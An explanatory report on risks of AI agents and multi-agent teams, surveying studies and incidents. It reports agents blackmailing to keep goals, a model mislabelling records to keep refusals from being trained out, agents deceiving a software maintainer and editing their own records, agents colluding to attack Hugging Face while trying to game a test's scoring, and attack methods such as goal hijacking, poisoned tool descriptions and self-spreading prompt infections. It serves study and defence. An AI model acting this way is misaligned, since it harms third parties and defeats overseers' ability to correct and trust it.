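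### Does the harmful choice require tools?

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the same dilemmas in different forms. In each dilemma, the model had to do something harmful or lose its goal. The simplest form required only a one-token answer, while the most elaborate put the model in charge of a mailbox where it had to find the facts itself.

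When the model made a one-token choice and then had to act, the choice predicted its tool call almost perfectly. The model's preference for harm was therefore already measurable in text, and the tool only let the model act on it. Bryan and colleagues' claims about bias lack this kind of paired comparison between answering and acting.

Still, the model chose harm more often when it had to respond with a tool call than when it could write freely. It chose harm less often the more of the dilemma it had to discover by itself.

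The lower rate did not mainly come from refusals. Jaipersaud and Creager split the usual measure into two parts:

Harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Suppose that out of 100 runs, eight end in blackmail, four in a refusal and 88 without a decision. The harmful-action rate is only 8%, but two thirds of the runs that reach a decision end in blackmail. A more capable agent that reached a decision every time might do far more harm, even with the same preferences. In the study's agentic settings, most of the runs without harm never reached a decision. The results come from a single model and may not hold for others.

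One of Lynch and colleagues' experiments involved no tools. A model read a record of another model refusing an instruction and had to label the record as compliant or non-compliant. The prompt said that records labelled non-compliant would be used to train that behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that records labelled *compliant* would be used this way, the rate fell to 16.7%.

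The records showed refusals on ethical grounds that Claude models tend to defend. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label only 11.1% of the time. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label. Such a model only returns a word, but if software acts on that word automatically, the model can influence events much as an agent does. A developer who looked only for harmful tool calls would miss this influence.

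### Agents that targeted real people

Simulations don't show whether an agent would behave the same way towards real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found out by accident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

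| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

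AISI's decisions made this possible. Its staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. They hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some instructions were also wrong, which made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules.

These decisions don't fully explain what the agents did. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, and some overstepped even when they had the information to solve the challenge properly. The security specialist Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Like a genie in a story, an agent may grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have allowed.

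AISI can't yet tell whether the agents recognized that their targets were real. The answer would help predict what they would do elsewhere, but the maintainer was a real person either way. The figures also can't serve as failure rates for ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

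Lynch and colleagues describe a real-world case. A maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. A chatbot could have written the same attack, but a person would have had to ask for it and publish it.

### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in everyday assistants. They ran six OpenClaw agents on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, each with its own virtual machine, memory and email account. The agents could also message people on Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study was designed to show which failures could happen and did not estimate how often each one occurs.

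Several problems arose when someone other than an agent's owner made a request:

| Request | What the agent did | What the setup contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an email that contains a secret | It reset its own email program and lost access to its mail | It had no tool for deleting a single email |
| List recent emails for an urgent project | It handed over 124 records and later the text of nine unrelated emails | It had no reliable way to check whom it should obey |
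| Forward an email that contains a social security number | It sent the whole email, after refusing to give out the number by itself | It could read all of its owner's mail |
| Watch a file for changes | It started two background programs that would never stop | It could run any command on its machine |
| Remember every conversation | It kept an ever-growing file, and ten large emails from the same person then overwhelmed the mail server | Outsiders could use up the owner's storage |

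The owner could have prevented the first failure by installing a tool for deleting emails. But the agent also had milder options, such as suggesting that the person change the password she wanted to keep secret. It asked for confirmation before the reset, but it asked her instead of its owner. It then claimed that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could probably fix from those that may require a different design. Adding a missing tool is easy, but making an agent reliably recognise who has authority over it is much harder, for the same reason that prompt injection is hard to stop. Some problems involve both kinds of failure. For example, a developer can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still post the workspace's contents in a public channel.

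A chatbot largely avoids these problems because it usually talks to one person and has no authority over anyone else's affairs. If the owner pastes in an email and asks for the social security number in it, the chatbot only tells him what he already knows, but an agent that gives a stranger the same answer leaks private information.

The agents also turned down several requests. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, despite assurances that it was only an exercise. Another refused to change a bank account number in its owner's stored mail, although it had access to the files. The agents showed little initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to work alone. This may be partly because their scheduling software was faulty.

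### Goal hijacking

In all these cases, the agent was pursuing a goal that came from its user or its own training. In goal hijacking, which Microsoft added to its list in June 2026, an attacker quietly replaces that goal.

Suppose a company asks a purchasing agent to find the cheapest reliable printer. A manufacturer has planted a buying guide that redefines "reliable" so that only its own printers qualify, and the agent reads the guide and adopts that definition. The agent still compares prices, writes a report and places an order. These steps all look like part of the job, but they now serve the manufacturer's interests instead of the company's.

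An ordinary prompt injection may add a visible extra step, such as an email to a stranger, which a filter could block. A hijacked agent may use only the tools its task requires, so to catch it, someone has to compare the result with the original request, preferably without relying on the agent's account of what the request meant.

Microsoft gives no success rate for goal hijacking. The closest evidence comes from Gadgil and colleagues, who planted a rule to recommend a particular credit card and found that some agents followed it. Their study did not measure how easily an attacker could plant such a rule. A chatbot could give the same biased recommendation, but an agent can also apply for the card.

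### Misleading tools and screens

A tool description can do harm even if the agent never uses the tool, whereas most attacks through documents work only if the agent opens the document that contains the attack. The payment assistant reads the description of its currency converter whether or not it calls the converter, so an instruction hidden there can affect how it uses the bank's own tool.

Companies already have ways to check third-party software, and Microsoft recommends extending them to tool descriptions. A company can scan descriptions for hidden instructions, verify who published a tool, and lock the version it uses so that the text can't change unnoticed after approval. None of these checks is enough alone. For example, a signature shows who published a description, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious one.

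Agents that operate a computer through its screen can be misled by what they see. Microsoft's examples include text too small for people to read, buttons outside the visible part of a window, and images that contain instructions. A clerk watching the payment assistant might see a normal invoice page and not know why the assistant clicked the wrong button.

A chatbot that accepts images can also misread a picture with hidden instructions, but it can't click on anything. To limit the damage, ordinary software can show the clerk the amount and recipient from the actual payment call before the money leaves. Microsoft recommends basing approval requests on the underlying tool calls because an agent's own description of an action could be misleading.

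Microsoft says that attacks through tool descriptions have moved from theory into practice, but its published findings don't include success rates for these attacks or for attacks through the screen. The browser tests of Opus 5 measured a related danger but don't show how well any of these methods would work.

### When people forget how to do the work

An agent can also cause harm by doing its job well for years. Bryan and colleagues class organisational knowledge loss as novel. In their scenario, a company lets an agentic system keep its financial records. The provider then goes out of business, and nobody at the company knows how to produce the accounts or how the system produced them.

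This can happen even if the agent makes no errors. A company loses knowledge when its people stop practising, and when agents deal with each other or attend meetings in their place. Bryan and colleagues add that fear of such a breakdown could tie a company to its provider, since switching would mean rebuilding the lost knowledge.

Lost knowledge can also weaken the human approval step. A clerk who has never matched an invoice to an order may approve a wrong payment even if the agent shows all the details. In the harm formula, this lowers c, the share of errors that somebody catches. If c falls from 50% to 25%, the number of uncaught errors rises by half, even though the agent makes no more errors than before.

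Bryan and colleagues support the claim with this scenario, not with measurements. They also describe knowledge loss as a form of overreliance, which can occur with chatbots too. A clerk who asks a chatbot about every invoice may forget the rules for due dates, but still has to make the payments and deal with suppliers. An agent can take over the whole job, so the loss could be greater.

A company could test this by having staff prepare one month's accounts without the agent, then comparing their speed and accuracy with records from before the company adopted the agent. To find out how much of any decline is specific to agents, the company would also need to test a similar team that had used only a chatbot.

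## What goes wrong between agents when nobody attacks them?

When a company replaces one agent with a team, the agents can also misunderstand each other's messages. A person can find a hallucination by checking a single output against the facts, but after a misunderstanding, each agent's output may look reasonable on its own.

Suppose the payment team of reader, checker and payer handles an invoice that a manager has approved on condition that the bank confirms the supplier's new account. The reader reports this as "approved, pending bank check". To keep messages short, the software that connects the agents has a model summarise each note, and it shortens this one to "approved". The payer, instructed to pay approved invoices, sends the money to an account that the bank would have rejected. The reader's note was accurate and the payer followed its instructions. The summary invented nothing,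 but it left out the bank check.

Most of the multi-agent entries on Bryan and colleagues' list involve an attacker, so the evidence on honest misunderstandings comes from other research.

### One message, step by step

A message between two agents passes through five steps, and each can go wrong in its own way:

| Step | What happens | Possible fault in the payment team |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The reader decides what the others need to know | It leaves out that the supplier changed banks last week |
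| Summarise | The reader or the software shortens the message | "Approved, pending bank check" becomes "approved" |
| Send | The software delivers the message | The result of the bank check arrives after the payment |
| Interpret | The payer works out what the message means | It takes "approved" to mean that every check is complete |
| Act | The payer chooses a tool call | It writes that it will wait for the bank, then pays anyway |

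*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents together, describes a similar set of faults. A sender can give wrong information, a receiver can misread correct information, and an agent can act against reasoning it has already shared with others. The framework adds that a group can gradually drift from its original objective, which can't be seen in any single message. For example, "pay every valid invoice on time" could turn into "pay every invoice on time" after several rounds of summaries.

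One remedy is a structured handoff, where agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. The payment team's form could have separate fields for the manager's approval and the bank check, and ordinary software could block any payment until the second field says "passed". This would have prevented the mistaken payment. But the reader could still enter "passed" by mistake. The company also has to know in advance which facts matter, because a form with no field for a recent change of bank would omit that fact every time.

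*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure what a summary costs. Let P(full) be the chance that the next agent succeeds if it starts from the full record, and P(summary) its chance if it starts from the summary. In the simplest case, where the length of the record doesn't affect the error rate, the handoff tax is

h = ln P(full) − ln P(summary)

As an invented example, suppose the payer handles 95% of invoices correctly with the full record and 80% with a summary. The tax is then 0.17. Because the tax is logarithmic, it adds up over successive handoffs. Three such handoffs have a total tax of 0.52, so the chance that all three succeed is 60% of what it would be with full records.

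Sending the full record can also hurt the result, because models often make more mistakes as their context grows. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) cites evidence that models answer questions less accurately when the relevant document is in the middle of a long context, and that this gets worse as the number of documents rises from 10 to 30. The general definition of the handoff tax therefore adds back the loss that would have come from attending to the full record. A summary can lose information and still improve the result if it keeps the facts the next agent needs.

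### Why teams fail in practice

The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected traces, which are full records of agents' messages and actions, from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. They counted a run as a failure if the team didn't achieve the task's objective. Working with expert annotators, they examined 150 traces and sorted the causes into 14 failure modes. Three annotators also labelled 15 traces independently, and their agreement scored 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to label more traces, and the published dataset contains more than 1,600.

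The 14 modes fall into three groups. System design issues come from how developers specify the task, the roles and the workflow. Inter-agent misalignment occurs when agents fail to share what they know, or to understand or use what other agents know. The third group is gaps in verification, where nobody properly checks the result.

Misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of the failures, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. Agents withhold information, fail to ask for clarification, stray from the task, or act against their own stated reasoning. Design and verification problems make up the other two thirds, and later papers disagree about which of them matters more. *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built from such failures, attributes most failures to faults in specification and coordination. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* instead lists misalignment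 and missing verification as the main causes.

The share for misalignment probably overstates how many failures only a team can have, because it includes some that a single agent can have, such as wandering off its task or saying that it will wait for the bank and then paying. Withholding information from another agent does require a team. The groups also overlap. The mistaken payment is a design fault because the developers let a model shorten notes that set conditions for payment, a communication fault because the condition disappeared, and a verification fault because nobody looked at the account before the money left. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows each failure to have several labels for this reason. Cemri and colleagues classified failures in particular frameworks and test tasks, so a company can't use their shares to predict how often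 its own team of agents will fail.

Better message formats would prevent only some of these failures. *ToMAS* points out that agents often fail to combine what they know even when every message arrives intact. Suppose the reader knows that a supplier has changed banks, and the checker knows that the company cancelled the order. If both report this accurately but the payer considers each fact separately, it may not realise that together they suggest a false invoice.

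### Sequential, supervised and free-form teams

In a sequential team, each agent passes its work to the next, as the reader, checker and payer do. In a supervised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In a free-form team, all the agents can talk to each other.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in teams of forecasting agents. In a sequential team, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a team whose agents criticised each other's forecasts, those with a correct minority view gave it up under pressure to agree. A team that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. These are single cases, but they suggest that each structure has a characteristic weakness.

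For *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted one error in teams of different shapes and tracked how many agents came to share it. They fitted the results with a model that resembles those for epidemics. Early on, each round multiplies the number of mistaken agents by about

(1 − δ) + β × ρ

- δ is the share of mistaken agents that drop the error in each round.
- β is how readily an agent adopts an error from another agent's message.
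- ρ describes how densely the messages connect the team. (Mathematically, it is the spectral radius of the network.)

The error spreads if β × ρ is greater than δ. In a team of five agents, ρ is 4 if every agent talks to every other, and 2 if four workers talk only to an orchestrator. With invented values of 0.2 for β and 0.5 for δ, the number of mistaken agents grows by 30% a round in the fully connected team and shrinks by 10% a round in the team with an orchestrator, even though agents in both teams are equally likely to accept an error from another agent.

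In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 because no message returns to an earlier agent, so an error can't circulate. But it can still cause a wrong payment by passing once from the reader to the payer. The number of mistaken agents is therefore not always a good measure of danger, and which agent controls the money can matter more.

In earlier studies summarised in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, teams with hierarchical oversight also coped better with faulty members than teams of equals did. Moderately sparse connections between agents worked best, because too many spread errors and too few block useful information as well as errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a way to compare designs before a failure by predicting how strongly errors will spread. Researchers measure how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combine these responses according to the team's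 structure.

An extra agent provides a second opinion only if it judges the same thing as another agent. If three agents each do a different part of a task, and each is right 95% of the time, the task succeeds 86% of the time. If all three instead read the same invoice and vote, the majority is right 99% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Most agent teams split the task into parts, so adding an agent usually adds another step that can fail.

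### How errors grow under different structures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, on tasks including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in Minecraft. Teams and single agents had the same tools and prompts, and matched amounts of computation.

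| Structure | How the agents work | Error amplification in traces | Average success | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% | None possible |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and software joins their answers together | 17.2 | 37.0% | 0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also talk to each other | 5.1 | 45.2% | 12.4% |
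| Centralised | An orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.8% |

The 17.2 is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues give a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply that independent teams fail 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and that decentralised teams fail slightly less often than a single agent.

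The agents in an independent team also never exchange messages, so misunderstandings between them can't explain the amplification figure of 17.2. Their errors go straight into the final answer because nobody compares the results. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure was no longer a statistically significant predictor of success.

The last column is more informative about communication because it covers misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents with different pictures of the current state. These failures were rare under an orchestrator but much more common once the agents could also talk to each other. Agents under an orchestrator also less often failed to use a fact they already had. This happened in 8.3% of cases for centralised teams, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. In these tests, supervision prevented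 more of these errors than it caused misunderstandings.

Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. Financial analysis splits easily into parts, so one agent can study company filings while another reads the news. Centralised teams succeeded on 63.1% of those tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents. On the Minecraft tasks, all four kinds of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. To make one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse on average.

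Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be that teams add little when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their other results are less certain. Two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each success rate. Wide margins are common in the field. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams with up to 16 agents, puts the margin at about 30 points for ten runs. Kim and colleagues also gave teams the same budget as single agents, so each team member could do less, whereas a company might be willing to pay more for a team. None of the four team structures they tested was a simple chain like the payment team.

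No one seems to have directly replicated the 17.2 figure, but other work supports the more general doubts about teams. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Kim and colleagues' results with an experiment by Tran and Kiela, in which agents debated multi-step questions. Debate beat a single agent by 7.7 points when each side could use only 100 tokens for thinking, but that limit cut off the reasoning of both. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points.

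*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a design that may avoid some of these problems. Its agents publish their findings to a shared store instead of handing work to each other. No agent has an assigned job, so nothing waits for one that fails. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step to a group of seven healthy ones, the group's score stayed at 19.4%. Performance on research questions kept improving up to 128 agents, while the rival designs showed the diminishing or negative returns that Kim and colleagues had found. But duplicated work matters less in research than in some other tasks. Two agents can find the same document without causing any harm, whereas two agents paying from the same list of unpaid invoices could both pay the same one.

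### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can understand each other's messages perfectly and still produce a bad result together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together. For example, two payers may both pay the same invoice, or each may leave it to the other until it is overdue. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, so the remedy is technical. Software can let an agent claim an invoice and lock it until payment is complete.

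In a conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. A company might tell its payment agent to hold on to cash as long as possible, while its parts supplier tells its own agent to stop deliveries to late payers. Each agent does what its owner asked, and the company runs out of parts. The agents need a rule for settling disputes, or a person with the authority to make an exception. A clearer message format wouldn't help, because they already interpret each other's messages correctly.

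Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else. If two suppliers let agents set their prices, the agents might learn that neither gains from undercutting the other, and the customer would pay more. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market. That case involved pricing software, so it shows that automated systems can collude but is only indirect evidence about agents built on language models.

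Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Better communication reduces miscoordination but also makes it easier for agents to collude. A company therefore has to decide which agents should be able to coordinate, and on what, before it tries to help them coordinate better.

### When agents agree too easily

A company might add more checkers to catch errors like the mistaken payment. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of bad invoices and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, only 2.8% of bad invoices get through. If all three use the same model and miss exactly the same invoices, 10% get through, the same as with one checker.

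Checkers with different views can also lose their independence by reading each other's messages. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed much more independent. Speaking order still mattered in groups of larger models. The paper suggests that more capable models write more persuasive explanations, which makes other agents more likely to defer to whoever spoke first.

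Discussion does help in some settings. Kim and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator or peer debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, where the answers are numbers that agents can check. An agent may correct the others when it can point to evidence, but give way when it only has a different opinion. This would reconcile the two findings, though neither study tested it directly.

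*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* recommends preserving disagreement, checking evidence and having people review high-risk cases. In the payment team, each checker could record its verdict before seeing the others'. If any checker objected, the invoice would go to a clerk, even if most of the others approved it. The company could measure how much its checkers conform by showing them a bad invoice with a false approval from another agent, then comparing their verdicts with the ones they give alone.

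Using different models might reduce shared blind spots, but it can also lower performance. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams whose agents worked as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. A company that adds a weaker model for diversity makes some errors independent but increases the total number.

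### The Hugging Face incident

In most of the failures above, agents cooperate too little or too badly, but agents can also cause harm by cooperating well. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. Without any outsider telling them to, they organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice target through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into this way. Agents with impossible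 tasks started to look for ways to cheat. Some noticed that a software service they all used also let them leave messages for each other.

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents agreed on signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting each other, but they still argued. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test but could inform the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to volunteer.

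Much of this effort rested on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required, but they held back because they thought the scoring system would also check the record of each run and reject answers obtained by cheating. They got this idea from a paper about the test. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, so the answers would have passed. Newcomers picked up the mistake from the board along with the useful discoveries, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the supposed check.

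The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. A few acted differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asks for the name of an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

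Conformity may not be the only reason for the high rate of participation. Agents may have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so many of them could have reached the same decision without influencing each other.

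### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the main board's messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. To check how complete the records were, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Their account of the scale of the communication and the general course of events is therefore well supported.

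Explanations of the agents' behaviour are less certain. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it studied. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. In at least 96 of the records, agents had run small tests in which they falsified what the record showed. All the falsifications the investigators found were obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

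It is also unclear how much the agents gained from working together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But they ran no experiment comparing the two, and they acknowledge that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. By 13 July, the group still had no general way to fool the scoring system. The investigators don't know why many runs had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the attack's known central coordinators.

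OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A reader in the LessWrong discussion calls these terms extremely restrictive and argues for mandatory investigations of severe incidents.

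OpenAI concluded that the agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion emerged more than two months before the attack, and that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

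OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The independent investigators did not test this claim, but they think the filters OpenAI had switched off for the evaluation would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The company's plans include stronger separation between systems and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning.

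Testing a single agent could have revealed part of the danger, because agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. But it could not have shown that they would take orders from a coordinator, sacrifice their own results for the group or recruit others. A developer has to run many agents together to observe those behaviors, in an environment where they cannot reach anyone else's systems.

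## How can an attacker exploit the trust between agents?

An agent in a team will often act on a message without checking who sent it, whether it is true, or whether the sender had the authority to ask. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have mistaken other agents' messages for legitimate instructions. No outsider arranged this, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

In the payment team, for example, the payer trusts the checker because it never sees the original order. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a payment agent treats another agent's analysis as authoritative but can't verify where it came from. Agents in an approval chain may also treat a confidence score as independent validation, so a compromised agent could gain influence just by reporting 95% confidence.

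Another agent's message reaches the model in the same stream of text as the owner's instructions, just as injected text does in indirect prompt injection. A team of agents also works only if its members usually do what the others ask.

### What the attacker changes

Bryan and colleagues list six novel security failures, which differ in what the attacker changes. Two of their scenarios include a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

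| Failure mode | What the attacker changes | Example scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | An existing agent's instructions or model | A jailbreak makes an agent refuse every later request, including those from other users |
| Agent injection | The membership of the team | Ten new agents all vote the same way in a team that decides by consensus |
| Agent impersonation | The agent behind a name | A second "security_agent" receives work meant for the real one |
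| Agent provisioning poisoning | The way new agents are created | Each new agent gets extra instructions that take effect only when a user's request contains a certain pattern |
| Agent flow manipulation | The order of work | An agent ends its output with a keyword that makes the software stop the task early |
| Multi-agent jailbreak | The text that agents pass along | The second-to-last agent unwittingly completes a jailbreak and sends it to the last one |

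A filter at the entrance misses a multi-agent jailbreak because the text becomes a recognisable jailbreak only after several agents have worked on it.

In inter-agent trust escalation, which Microsoft added in 2026, the attacker makes an agent appear to have more authority than it does. Suppose a hidden instruction has compromised the reader agent in the payment team. The reader tells an orchestrator that it is acting for the finance director and needs access to the bank, and the orchestrator grants access without checking the claim.

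These failures give an attacker different ways into a system, but they often cause the same damage. Bryan and colleagues expect agent injection and provisioning poisoning to have the same impact as agent compromise, and a multi-agent jailbreak is mainly a way to compromise an agent.

### A false checker

Suppose a thief adds an agent called "checker" to the payment team, and the software starts sending invoices to it instead of to the real checker. The fake checker approves the thief's invoice, and the payer sends the money. If the fake checker passes all other invoices to the real one, the team's work looks normal.

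The thief could get the same payment without adding an agent. A hidden instruction in the invoice could compromise the real checker, or the thief could manipulate the flow so that the invoice skips the checker and reaches the payer marked as approved. All three attacks look much the same to the payer, but the company needs different defences against them. A list of authorised agents would keep out the false checker but not the compromised one, which is already on the list. To stop an invoice from skipping the checker, the payment software has to refuse any invoice that has no record of a check.

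### A vote with ten planted agents

Suppose five honest agents vote on whether to accept a new supplier, and an attacker adds ten agents that always vote yes. Even if all five honest agents vote no, the supplier wins by ten votes to five. Requiring a two-thirds majority wouldn't help, because ten is exactly two thirds of fifteen.

An attacker needs six planted agents to outvote five honest ones that all agree, but only two if the honest agents are split three to two against the supplier.

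The remedy is to decide in advance which agents can vote. The attacker would then have to compromise at least three of the five. But if all five use the same model and read the same document, one instruction hidden in it could compromise all five.

### Prompts that spread from agent to agent

Many agents in a team never read anything from outside, but an attack can still reach them through the agents that do. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed this in *Prompt Infection* by planting a prompt that told an agent to repeat it in its output, so that the next agent would read it too. To steal data, the prompt had to take over at least three agents, one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to write code to send it out.

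Lee and Tiwari tested teams of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The self-copying prompt succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier messages than when they shared the whole history. GPT-4o followed the prompt less often, but when it did, it copied the prompt and carried out the malicious task more accurately.

In another test, GPT-4o agents in a simulated town met in random pairs, and one of them started out infected with the prompt. The prompt reached all the agents after an average of 4.7 rounds in a town of ten and about 10.7 rounds in a town of fifty. The spread depended on a trick that made the agents' memory system rate the prompt as highly important. Without the trick, the infection died out after about three rounds.

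Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, went further by attacking unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a framework that people already use. The attack arrived through a web page, a malicious skill file or a direct message from an infected agent. A trial counted as a success only if the victim wrote the attacker's instructions into its own configuration file, carried them out after a restart and then passed them on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials.

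| Model | Web page | Malicious skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

Letting infected agents try up to three times raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. Refusing the harmful command didn't always stop the spread. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the planted command in 48% of trials but passed the instructions on in 55%.

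In a separate test of chains of up to five infections, the attack travelled furthest through skills, averaging 4.8 infections. It averaged 3.0 through direct messages because each agent reworded the instructions, so a coordinator's order could become a suggestion from a peer.

Zhang and colleagues ran all of this on an isolated network, and none of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also projected how the attack might spread among 40,000 agents. In their model, an outbreak dies out only if

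(1 + k × a) × (1 − g) < 1

- k is the number of other agents that each infected agent contacts per round.
- a is the attack's success rate.
- g is the share of infected agents that people clean up each round.

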